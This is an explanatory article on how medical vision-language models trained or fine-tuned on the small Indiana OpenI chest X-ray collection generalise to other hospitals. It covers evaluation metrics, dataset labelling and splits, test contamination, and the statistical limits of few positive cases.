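# How well medical vision-language models trained on small single-hospital datasets such as OpenI work at other hospitals

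## What is a medical vision-language model, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that learns from medical images and text together. Much of the work uses chest radiographs, because hospitals take them in large numbers and radiologists write a report on each examination. Given a new radiograph, a VLM can pick the description that fits it, answer a question such as whether the patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), or draft the report. Image classifiers, an older kind of system, learn from images and a fixed list of labels and can return only labels on that list.

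Developers test a VLM on whatever data they have, but a hospital considering it wants to know how well it will work with the hospital's own patients, scanners and radiologists' habits. People say a model "generalises" if it works well there. A model can generalise in one sense and fail in another, and telling these senses apart takes some knowledge of how the models produce an answer from an image and what the standard scores measure.

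### Matching a radiograph to a sentence

A contrastive model has an image encoder and a text encoder, neural networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of images and texts in one shared space. A well-known early example for chest X-rays is CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) presented in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They trained it on 377,110 pairs of a chest radiograph and its report from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, to predict which report belongs to which image. This pulls the embeddings of a matching image and report together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Nobody has to label an image as showing pneumonia, because the report already contains that information.

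To turn such a model into a test for a disease, a user writes two sentences, one for presence and one for absence, and checks which lies closer to the radiograph. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for tuberculosis with sentences such as "a chest radiograph with tuberculosis" and "a chest radiograph with no evidence of tuberculosis". Write *v* for the image's embedding, *q*₁ for that of the positive sentence and *q*₀ for that of the negative one, all scaled to length one. The score for image *x* is then

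$$s(x)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\, v\cdot q_1)}{\exp(\alpha\, v\cdot q_0)+\exp(\alpha\, v\cdot q_1)}$$

The product *v·q* measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1, and α is a positive number that the model learns in training. If a radiograph has similarity 0.32 to the positive sentence and 0.30 to the negative one, the score is 0.88 when α is 100 and 0.73 when α is 50. Both values of α rank patients in the same order, because the score always rises with the difference between the two similarities. The score looks like a probability of disease, but the formula does not ensure that it is one.

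The classifier consists of both the network and the sentences, so changing the sentences can change its performance. In that audit, the model CheXficient had an AUROC on one tuberculosis dataset of 0.795 with the standard sentences, 0.835 with sentences in the style of a report, and 0.622 with sentences stating that tuberculosis "is present" or "is absent". AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and three datasets, 21 of 48 such changes of wording moved the AUROC by more than chance would explain.

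### Writing an answer

A generative model produces text. An image encoder, often one trained contrastively, cuts the radiograph into patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. A small connecting layer converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model takes in the image tokens and the user's question, computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, adds one to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on images paired with their reports, adjusting it to make the radiologist's actual next word more probable.

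Google's MedGemma family includes both designs. Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement describes MedSigLIP, a 400-million-parameter encoder that matches images to text, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes it alongside a language model that writes answers. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google kept the image encoder fixed for the next version and trained the language part further. Open generative models now include the chest X-ray models CheXagent and CheXOne, as well as MedGemma 2, the follow-up to MedGemma 1.5 that Google announced on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026).

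A generated answer is harder to score than a number. Researchers usually score a generated report by comparing it with one a radiologist wrote. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote the radiologists' reports in a terser style while keeping their clinical content, and CheXOne rose from third to first among nine models on one common measure. These comparisons therefore partly measure whether a model writes the way the reference hospital does.

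Asking a model about single findings avoids the problem of style, but the answers can depend on how the questions are asked. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* that these models' interfaces commonly return only "present" or "absent", with no score. They asked three models about the same six findings, both all together and one at a time. MedGemma 4B and CheXagent gave the same verdict both ways in 89.7% and 85.1% of cases, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because both versions often return "absent". Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.20 for MedGemma 4B and 0.52 for CheXagent, on a scale where 1 is perfect. LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, marked every finding as absent when asked about them together (60,070 judgements) and as present when asked about them one at a time, so its answers did not depend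 on the radiograph.

A researcher with access to the model's internals can compute a score by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, but a hospital that sees only the final answer cannot.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on as much data as the developers can collect. It can happen in more than one round. Google built MedSigLIP by taking SigLIP, a general image-and-text model, and training it further on X-rays, pathology slides and photographs of skin and eyes. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights by training it on a smaller, more specific dataset. In zero-shot use, the weights stay the same and the user supplies only the sentences or the question.

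People do confuse zero-shot use with fine-tuning. The 2026 overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* credits CheXzero's radiologist-level results to fine-tuning on a little labelled data, but Tiu and colleagues used no labelled data for training and reported the result because it was zero-shot. CheXzero's average AUROC over five findings was 0.889 on images from Stanford, which had supplied none of the training pairs. This is evidence that a model trained at one hospital can work at another, though the training hospital had supplied hundreds of thousands of examples.

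Few groups have an archive of that size. Even a small share of labels is expensive. Tiu and colleagues note that 1% of the labels in three large public chest X-ray collections already means between 1,000 and 2,243 of them. Training on reports avoids the labelling, but hospitals rarely release their reports. An open pretrained model avoids much of this problem because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. The smaller version of MedGemma 2 runs in about 4 to 5 GB of memory once compressed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2* (2026), so a hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient data there. The article also reports Google's warning that medical institutions must fine-tune and validate the model for their own use.

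Fine-tuning also tends to raise scores. Google said that MedGemma 4B reached the best published level on chest X-ray report writing after fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model, a small group needs a few thousand publicly available radiographs with reports. OpenI meets that need with about 4,000 reports, all from one hospital network in Indiana.

### What the scores measure

In this invented example, a model looks for pleural effusion in 100 patients, 20 of whom have it. Each row below groups the patients who received the same score.

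| Model's score | Patients | With effusion | Without effusion | Share with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 60 | 1 | 59 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

To turn a model's scores into decisions, someone must choose an operating threshold, the score at or above which an output counts as positive. At a threshold of 0.60, the model flags 15 of the 20 patients with effusion, a sensitivity of 75%, and correctly clears 75 of the 80 patients without it, a specificity of 94%. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raises sensitivity to 95% (19 of 20) but reduces specificity to 74% (59 of 80). Because the same model can produce both results, a reported sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

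AUROC does not use a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 patients who have effusion with each of the 80 who do not gives 1,600 pairs. The patient with effusion has the higher score in 1,475 of them, counting a tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.92. AUROC depends on who the negative patients are. When Akhtar and colleagues kept the same 200 tuberculosis images but replaced 800 healthy people with 800 who had other illnesses, MedSigLIP's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.647.

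Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The invented model is almost perfectly calibrated. For example, 60% of the patients who score 0.60 have an effusion.

All of these figures measure agreement with a reference label, which software usually extracts from the radiologist's report, and not with the patient's true condition. The two can differ substantially. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, a researcher in medical imaging read 150 studies without seeing the models' outputs and agreed only moderately with the datasets' labels (0.50 on the chance-corrected scale).

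### Internal tests, external tests and three claims

An internal test uses unseen data from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An external test uses data from other hospitals. Akhtar and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier, not a VLM, on 5,280 images from a single tuberculosis dataset, which is roughly the size of OpenI. Its AUROC was 0.999 on held-out images from the same dataset, but 0.629 on each of two other collections, one from Shenzhen, China, and one from Montgomery County in the United States. Some images in the different collections looked alike, so the researchers removed every possible duplicate and retrained the model. The external AUROCs rose to 0.733 and 0.678, still far below the internal one.

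It can be hard to know whether a test of a pretrained model is external. CheXficient's pretraining data included VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, so its good result on that dataset does not show that it works at an unfamiliar hospital. For models trained on web images or private archives, outsiders often cannot check whether the training data included images from the test hospital.

Suppose the invented effusion model is now used at a second hospital, again with 20 effusions among 100 patients, where differences in the X-ray equipment halve every score. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the group that used to score 0.20 now scores 0.10 and falls below the threshold, so sensitivity drops from 95% to 75%. The scores are also wrong as probabilities, because nine in ten of the patients who score 0.45 have an effusion.

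At a third hospital, the model scores patients with and without effusion just as it did at the first, but effusion is much rarer, with 20 cases among 820 patients. AUROC, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. However, only 6 of the 46 patients with a score of 0.60 (13%) have an effusion.

Saying that a model generalises can mean that it still ranks patients correctly at a new hospital, that its threshold still gives the intended sensitivity, or that its probabilities are still accurate. A department that uses the model to decide which radiographs to read first needs only the ranking, while one that lets the model clear patients without human review depends on the threshold. A ranking failure is harder to fix than a threshold failure, because a hospital with some labels of its own can reset the threshold, but doing so doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients.

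Real models can also rank patients well in a new dataset while missing their intended sensitivity or giving poorly calibrated scores. Akhtar and colleagues set each VLM's threshold to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one dataset, then applied it unchanged to four test sets. MedSigLIP ranked patients better in the Shenzhen test set than in the dataset used to set its threshold (AUROC 0.907 against 0.820), probably because Shenzhen's negative cases are all normal radiographs, but its sensitivity there was 87%, below the 95% target. CheXficient ranked the Shenzhen patients even better, with an AUROC of 0.950, but its scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 25 percentage points on average.

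Only 4 of the 16 transfers kept the 95%, and two of those four belong to a general-purpose model that flagged nearly everybody, with specificities of 4% and 3%. Several of the misses are small, and the three medical models reached only 92% to 94% even on held-out images from the original dataset, so a miss doesn't necessarily show that a model got worse when transferred.

If a generative model returns only "present" or "absent", a hospital cannot check how well it ranks cases or whether its probabilities are accurate, and cannot adjust a decision threshold. The hospital can measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients for one wording of the question, but has to measure them again if the question changes.

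## What does the OpenI collection contain, and what is it used for?

Many small groups use OpenI for fine-tuning, but it began as material for a search engine. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs Open-i, a website for searching the images in biomedical articles, and added the Indiana reports and their images in the mid-2010s. The NLM team wanted a search for a finding to return patients who had it and skip reports that rule it out, and this aim shaped the labels that model developers now use.

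### How the NLM built and labelled it

*Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval* (Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of 3,996 reports, one per patient, from the Indiana Network for Patient Care, a database of hospital records, and 8,121 images from the hospitals' own archives. Software removed identifying details, and people checked its work. The software caught every identifier in the reports but also removed some harmless words, which made a few findings impossible to interpret. In the images, identifying details of two patients stayed visible. The team warned that images scanned from film need special attention, so at least some of the collection is apparently scanned film, which can look different from a digital radiograph.

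The blanks appear in the reports as XXXX. One report describes blunting of "the left costophrenic XXXX", where the missing word is surely "angle" (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, which fluid fills first). In some other reports, readers can't tell what the missing words were.

*Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, by Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, describes how the reports were labelled. A clinician and a medical librarian each read 3,955 reports, compared their answers, and asked a third annotator to settle the rare disagreements. They first marked each report as normal or abnormal, and 2,314 were abnormal. They then assigned the abnormal reports 6,519 labels in total, nearly three each, from a list of 177 terms they had drawn up for the purpose.

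The annotators worked from the text of the reports, so a label reflects what a radiologist wrote and how the annotators treated doubt. They coded a finding as present if the radiologist described it with "probably", "likely" or one of three similar phrases, and left most other hedged findings uncoded. In the report with the blunted angle, the radiologist thought the cause might be a lasting pleural effusion or scarring, and the annotators coded only the blunting. Anyone who treats a missing code as a "no" will count this patient as free of effusion.

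Some developers prefer OpenI because people labelled it. Monajatipoor, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues (2021) chose it for their model, BERTHop, over two much larger collections with machine-made labels. Their choice was reasonable, because the NLM's two automatic tools found only 29% and 41% of the correct terms in the OpenI reports. But BERTHop takes both the radiograph and the radiologist's report as input, and the annotators coded the labels from that report. Its average AUROC of about 0.98 over 14 findings is therefore weak evidence that it can read an X-ray.

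### Why papers quote different sizes

Most papers give OpenI's size as 7,470 images and 3,955 reports. The review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* gives these numbers for the finished dataset and larger ones for what the NLM team collected. Researchers then select from the 7,470 images to suit their task.

OpenI contains both frontal and lateral (side) views, but the labels distinguishing them were inconsistent. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) needed only frontal views for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, so they sorted 402 images by hand and trained a network to sort the rest. The network classified all 102 test images correctly, and 3,807 frontal images remained.

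Developers of report-writing models usually want both views of each patient. *Intensive Vision-guided Network for Radiology Report Generation* (2024) kept 5,910 images and 2,955 reports, two images per report. The number of reports probably fell because about 1,000 studies lack one of the two views. The paper's explanation is that images without reports were dropped, but that would not reduce the number of reports. Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman (2022), in *Improving Chest X-Ray Report Generation by Leveraging Warm Starting*, used the same 2,955 studies: 2,069 for training, 296 for choosing settings and 590 for testing. This split comes from an earlier report generator, R2Gen, and the public leaderboard *ReXrank* (2024) uses the same 590 test studies.

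Papers report different totals because they filter the collection differently. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-modal Understanding and Generation for Medical Images and Text...*, counted 3,851 reports and used 3,547 image-report pairs, while Monajatipoor and colleagues ended up with 3,684 pairs. Two papers that report results on OpenI may therefore have tested on different patients.

### Which hospitals the data come from

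OpenI is better described as data from one hospital network in Indiana than as a single-institution dataset, as people often call it. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), the data come from two hospital systems within the Indiana network. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* (2021) describes the source as various hospitals affiliated with the Indiana University School of Medicine.

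The mixture of hospitals would be useful if researchers could, for example, train on one Indiana hospital and test on another, but no image is labeled with its hospital. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) wanted to know whether a model's embeddings reveal where an image came from. Without hospital labels, they used the folders in which their copy of the images was stored. A simple classifier could predict the folder from the embedding, but the folders may reflect only how somebody arranged the files, and they do not claim to have identified hospitals. Zech and colleagues also could not find out in which years the images were taken.

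An audit by Yu and colleagues mistakenly describes OpenI as coming from a national research hospital in the United States. That description fits the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the source of another large chest X-ray collection. The NLM is also part of the NIH, which may explain the mix-up. The audit correctly describes the patients as routine outpatients.

### Who the patients are

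In *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), the reviewers warn that a collection of outpatients lacks portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside of people too ill to move, and central lines (tubes into a large vein). The NLM annotators did code some indwelling catheters, so tubes of some kind do appear. Still, the contrast with a hospital's inpatients is large. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 31,838 of the 39,574 radiographs with a record of the method were portable. Zech and colleagues set the three collections side by side:

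| | OpenI | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal images | 3,807 | 42,396 | 112,120 |
| Patients | 3,683 | 12,904 | 30,805 |
| Mean age, years | 49.6 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| Female | 57.3% (of 1,122 with sex recorded) | 44.8% | 43.5% |
| Pneumonia | 39 (1.0%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Consolidation | 26 (0.7%) | 25,318 (59.7%) | 4,667 (4.2%) |
| Edema | 45 (1.2%) | 7,144 (16.9%) | 2,303 (2.1%) |
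| Hernia | 46 (1.2%) | 228 (0.5%) | 227 (0.2%) |
| Emphysema | 62 (1.6%) | 1,308 (3.1%) | 2,516 (2.2%) |
| Nodule | 104 (2.7%) | 569 (1.3%) | 6,323 (5.6%) |
| Effusion | 142 (3.7%) | 19,536 (46.1%) | 13,307 (11.9%) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 307 (8.1%) | 16,713 (39.4%) | 11,535 (10.3%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 328 (8.6%) | 14,285 (33.7%) | 2,772 (2.5%) |

Most findings are rarer in OpenI than in either of the other collections, but cardiomegaly is more than three times as common in OpenI as in the NIH data. Only 29% of OpenI images have the patient's sex recorded, so nobody can properly check whether a model works equally well for the men and women in the collection.

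Some of these differences come from the labelling. People coded the Indiana reports, a rule-based program labelled the NIH ones, and Zech and colleagues trained a third system on 405 Mount Sinai reports that they had labelled by hand. A report that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, and that the Indiana annotators left uncoded, might have counted as positive under another system. Labelling differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.0% and 34.2%, but they make small gaps, such as 1.0% versus 1.2%, hard to interpret.

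The annotators marked 2,314 reports, or 59%, as abnormal, but the nine findings in the table would cover only 1,099 images, or 29%, even if no patient had two of them. About half of the abnormal reports, or more, must therefore have been marked for other reasons. The vocabulary includes bone spurs and osteoporosis, and when the annotators reviewed their work they added 342 codes, mostly for long-standing changes in the bones.

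### Training set, fine-tuning set, external test

OpenI was the most common dataset in the 2024 review, where 50 of the articles used it. Researchers use it in three ways.

Some papers train a model on part of OpenI and test it on the rest. For example, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Medical Report Generation via Customized Prompt Tuning* (2025) splits the studies 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets, with no patient in more than one set. Keeping patients separate is easy in OpenI because each patient has one report. But this is still an internal test, and even the de-identification software was the same for every patient.

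Others pretrain on a larger collection and fine-tune on OpenI. Moon and colleagues pretrained MedViLL on 89,395 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and then fine-tuned it on OpenI. They presented this as a test of generalisation to a completely unseen dataset. OpenI was new to the pretrained model, but the model had learned from Indiana examples by the time it was tested. The experiment can show that pretraining on Boston data helps a model adapt to Indiana when some Indiana data is available for training. The amount can be small. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared image encoders on writing OpenI reports with only 10% of the training data, fewer than 400 reports. Its two encoders, which had been trained on X-rays of many parts of the body, beat two rivals on every measure.

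The third group keeps OpenI out of training and uses it as an external test. Zech and colleagues did this for their pneumonia classifiers. *CCS* (2026), a paper on choosing the best of several draft reports, trained on 162,955 MIMIC-CXR records and no OpenI studies. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026), which presents another report generator, also tests on OpenI without training on it. These experiments measure how well models trained elsewhere work in Indiana, so they don't show how well a model fine-tuned on OpenI would work at other hospitals.

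OpenI cannot serve as an external test for a model that trained on it, even if the training and test patients are strictly separate. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UniRG-CXR, a Microsoft model trained on more than 560,000 studies from four public collections, including OpenI. On ReXrank's 590 OpenI studies, it beat the previous best model by over 50% on the leaderboard's main measure, which Liu and colleagues cited as a sign of strong generalisation. This was an internal result, because the model had trained on other OpenI studies. They made up less than 1% of its training data, but even a few thousand reports can teach a model how Indiana's radiologists phrase things. Liu and colleagues evidently saw the problem, because they also trained a version without OpenI, and its OpenI result, which is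 external, also beat the earlier models. Anyone comparing two models' OpenI scores on a leaderboard has to find out whether each score is internal or external.

### Test data in the pretraining

OpenI can be hard to keep out of a model's training data. For about a decade, anyone has been able to download it for free without applying for access, and it has been used to train components that other people reuse. The 2021 tuberculosis paper used it to pretrain networks. Bouaziz and colleagues excluded one image encoder from their external OpenI results because it had already been pretrained on OpenI.

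The different subsets make this problem worse. Suppose one group trains an encoder on most of the 3,684 pairs in BERTHop's version, and a second group builds on that encoder and tests on the standard 590 studies. Unless the first group used the R2Gen split, many of the 590 will have been in the encoder's training data, so the second group's test won't even be a clean internal one.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four methods of detecting contamination from the finished model. They used sets of questions about medical images, but not OpenI. One method compares the probability a model assigns to the published order of the questions with the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file should not rate the published order as more probable. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA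 benchmark, all five of the medical and general models they tested, including MedGemma 4B, rated the published order as more probable. BLIP-2, an older general model used as a control, did not. On another benchmark, the control gave the same signal as a suspect model, and they traced it to the way the file groups its questions.

Xu and colleagues also searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles for near-copies of the test images. In the SLAKE benchmark, 19.8% of images had an extremely close match according to one image encoder and 4.2% according to another. Among the 20 images that met the strictest criterion, they found the same kind of picture from different patients, with at most one doubtful case. Medical images of the same view look so alike that similarity alone cannot prove copying. The remaining two methods flagged the control model as readily as the others, and they advise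 against relying on either method alone.

The best evidence of whether a model was trained on OpenI is usually the developer's own list of training data, which covers only the training the developer did. UniRG-CXR started from Qwen3-VL, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu and colleagues could remove OpenI from their own training data but had no control over what Qwen3-VL had already been trained on. Xu and colleagues found signs that Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, had been trained on the SLAKE questions.

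## What goes wrong when a dataset holds few cases of one condition?

A developer may learn little from testing a model on OpenI, even after keeping the test patients out of every stage of training, because so few patients have any given finding. The annotators marked pneumonia in 39 of the 3,807 frontal images. A random 20% test split of 761 images would include 8 pneumonia images on average, but could easily include 4 or 12.

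### What eight cases can measure

Suppose a model finds all 8 pneumonia cases in a test set. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a model that catches only 63% of cases in the long run would also find all 8 about one time in 40 (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025). The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, the range of true sensitivities under which the result would not be too unlikely, runs from 63% to 100%. If the model misses one of the 8, the interval runs from 47% to almost 100%.

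Specificity can be estimated more precisely, because the split also has about 753 patients without pneumonia. If a model correctly classifies 90% of them, the interval for its specificity is roughly 88% to 92%. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model can detect pneumonia, because a program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image is right 99% of the time.

AUROC uses both groups of patients, but the smaller group limits its precision. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982:

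$$SE(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1\,n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here *A* is the AUROC, *n*₁ the number of patients with the finding and *n*₀ the number without it. *Q*₁ estimates the probability that two random positive cases both outscore one negative case, and *Q*₂ the probability that one positive case outscores two negative ones. For an AUROC of 0.80 with 8 positives and 753 negatives, the standard error is about 0.095. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99.

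The same calculation for other findings in a 20% split of OpenI gives:

| Finding | Expected positives | Lowest plausible sensitivity if the model finds them all | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 5 | 48% | 0.119 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 63% | 0.095 |
| Edema | 9 | 66% | 0.089 |
| Nodule | 21 | 84% | 0.059 |
| Effusion | 28 | 88% | 0.051 |
| Cardiomegaly | 66 | 95% | 0.033 |

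Adding more healthy patients would hardly help, since even with an unlimited number of them the standard error for pneumonia would still be 0.094. Cross-validation helps more because it uses every image for testing once, including all 39 pneumonia cases. This cuts the standard error to about 0.043, which still leaves a margin of error of 0.08 either way.

The formula assumes a particular distribution of scores, so its intervals are approximate. Zech and colleagues used all of OpenI as an external test and computed intervals from their classifiers' actual scores. For a model with an AUROC of 0.815, they got an interval of 0.745 to 0.885, a little narrower than the formula's 0.73 to 0.90.

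Even a test set with 39 cases of a condition can miss a real drop in performance. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier at Mount Sinai, where its AUROC was 0.802. Its AUROC was 0.756 on OpenI, which had 39 pneumonia cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its fall to 0.717 on the NIH data was significant, because that test set had roughly 270 pneumonia cases. If the classifier had done just as badly on OpenI, the test would have detected the fall only about half the time. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of cases may have concealed some drops.

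These intervals also cover only the uncertainty due to chance in which Indiana patients ended up in the test set. Differences between Indiana and another hospital add further uncertainty.

### Picking the best model, or the luckiest

Developers mostly use such tests to compare models. Two models that read the same 8 images tend to make errors on the same patients, so some of the chance error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single model, 0.095. One model would then have to score about 0.19 higher than the other for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. For cardiomegaly, with 66 cases, a difference of about 0.07 would be enough. Papers on new methods often report improvements of around 0.02 on OpenI, which is too small to confirm for either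 finding.

Averaging AUROC over several findings hides the problem but does not remove it. The average usually gives each finding equal weight, so consolidation, with 5 test cases, affects it as much as cardiomegaly does.

Developers use the validation split to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and it is usually smaller than the test split. In a 7:1:2 division, it would have about 4 pneumonia cases. A model that truly finds 75% of cases has a 32% chance of finding all 4. If a developer tries ten settings that are all this good, and their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one finds all 4. In practice the settings fail on many of the same patients, which lowers that figure, but the developer is still choosing partly by luck. The chosen setting will then tend to do worse on the test split, where 8 pneumonia cases may be too few to show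 the drop.

Having few cases affects operating thresholds most. With only 4 or 8 cases, a threshold with at least 95% sensitivity has to catch every one, because missing one of 8 already lowers sensitivity to 88%. The threshold therefore equals the lowest score the model gave any of them, and replacing one patient in the split could change it considerably.

### This disease against whatever else was there

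A small number of cases also affects what a model learns, and so does the choice of the other images. A classifier learns to separate two piles of images. Let π be the share of training images that show the disease, *p*₁(*x*) the probability of an image *x* among them, and *p*₀(*x*) its probability among the rest. With unlimited data, the score that minimises the usual training objective is

$$s^*(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_1(x)}{\pi\,p_1(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_0(x)},\qquad p_0(x)=\sum_k w_k\,p_{0,k}(x)$$

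The sum is over the kinds of patient among the negatives, such as healthy people and people with heart failure, and *w*ₖ is the share of negatives that are of kind *k*. The score depends on *p*₀ as much as on *p*₁, so changing the negatives changes the ideal classifier even if the images of the disease stay the same.

Suppose a hazy patch appears in 80% of pneumonia images, 5% of healthy ones and 60% of those with fluid in the lungs from heart failure. If all the training images without pneumonia are of healthy people, the patch is 16 times as common in the pneumonia images, and the model will treat it as strong evidence of pneumonia. If they are all of heart failure patients, the patch is only 1.3 times as common and the model must look for something else. A model trained on the first dataset would flag most of the heart failure patients in a hospital ward. It would still score very well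 on a test split from its own dataset, because that split has no heart failure patients. OpenI has a milder form of this problem. At most 29% of its images show any of the nine findings that Zech and colleagues counted, so a model trained on it learns mainly to tell pneumonia patients from fairly healthy outpatients.

Images of different conditions can also differ in ways unrelated to disease. Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?*, collected 423 COVID-19 radiographs from an Italian radiology society, journal articles, websites and a physician in Spain. Their normal and viral pneumonia images came from two other public datasets, one of which contained children's X-rays. Their best model separated COVID-19 from normal images with 99.7% accuracy. But since no source supplied both kinds of image, a model could reach that accuracy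 by distinguishing the sources, or adults from small children. Other researchers built detectors the same way. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (2023) lists eight collections that researchers used for controls, and the 2023 review notes that the images in one of them come from a pediatric hospital.

A network can detect disease from parts of an X-ray outside the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) took 93,203 images from the Spanish collection PadChest and blanked out a rectangle covering the lungs before training a classifier. The classifier still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60, so something else in the remaining border of the image was informative. PadChest covers many conditions, and a dataset with only one is unlikely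 to be less prone to this problem.

With few cases, a model can mistake features unrelated to the disease or the hospital for signs of disease. A 70% training split of OpenI has 27 pneumonia images. If a harmless feature, such as a style of film marker, appears in 20% of all images, the chance that it appears in at least a third of those 27 is about 7%. With 270 cases, this would practically never happen. A network can pick up thousands of such features, so many will look like signs of pneumonia by chance. These chance associations also reduce accuracy on new images from Indiana, so a large enough internal test would expose them. A test with 8 pneumonia cases often won't, and an internal test of any size will miss a feature that accompanies the disease throughout the hospital.

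### Tuberculosis among the healthy and the sick

Akhtar and colleagues measured how much the choice of negatives matters in their September 2026 audit. They ran four VLMs zero-shot on 12,200 chest X-rays from four datasets, with five families of prompts. Besides CheXficient and MedSigLIP, they tested BioMedCLIP, which was trained on figures and captions from biomedical articles, and, as a comparison, OpenCLIP, which was trained on general web images.

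The swap of healthy controls for sick ones that lowered MedSigLIP's AUROC used the dataset TBX11K, and the researchers ran it on all four models. The tuberculosis images and the prevalence stayed fixed. In VinDr-CXR they could go further and compare 164 tuberculosis images with patients who had a named disease: 210 with pneumonia and 73 with a lung tumor. The AUROCs were:

| Model | TBX11K: healthy | TBX11K: sick | VinDr-CXR: no finding | VinDr-CXR: pneumonia | VinDr-CXR: lung tumor |
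|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

Using patients with other diseases as controls lowered every model's AUROC, by 0.075 to 0.306. OpenCLIP's fell least, but it was already low. Against pneumonia and lung tumors, all three medical models fell below 0.5, which means they usually gave patients with the other disease higher tuberculosis scores than patients with tuberculosis. For CheXficient against pneumonia, however, the interval (0.404 to 0.524) includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

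The models seem to respond partly to abnormality in general. Akhtar and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, but they did not examine which parts of the images drove the scores, and some of the tuberculosis patients may also have had other diseases. The VinDr-CXR labels are also weaker than ideal because they record radiologists' impressions, not laboratory tests for the bacterium. None of these VLMs was trained on a tuberculosis-only dataset for this experiment, so it gives direct evidence about choosing test patients but only indirect evidence about training. The wording of the prompts may have an effect similar to that of the negative cases in training. The main set of negative sentences includes "a normal chest x-ray without tuberculosis", which encourages a comparison with healthy lungs.

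An overall AUROC can hide this because it averages the AUROCs against each kind of negative, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. MedSigLIP's overall AUROC of 0.800 on TBX11K is halfway between its 0.953 against healthy controls and its 0.647 against sick ones because half of the controls are sick. With a different mix of controls, the same model could score anywhere between those two values. CheXficient's 0.878 on VinDr-CXR looks high because 2,051 of the 2,836 negatives have no finding.

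The problem remains even if a hospital lets a model decide only when it is confident and sends the other cases to a radiologist, as some plan to do. Akhtar and colleagues ranked the images by the model's confidence and averaged its error rate over every cut-off, from keeping only the most confident answer to keeping them all. MedSigLIP's average error rate was 1.7% with healthy controls and 44.7% with sick controls, so many of its mistakes were confident ones.

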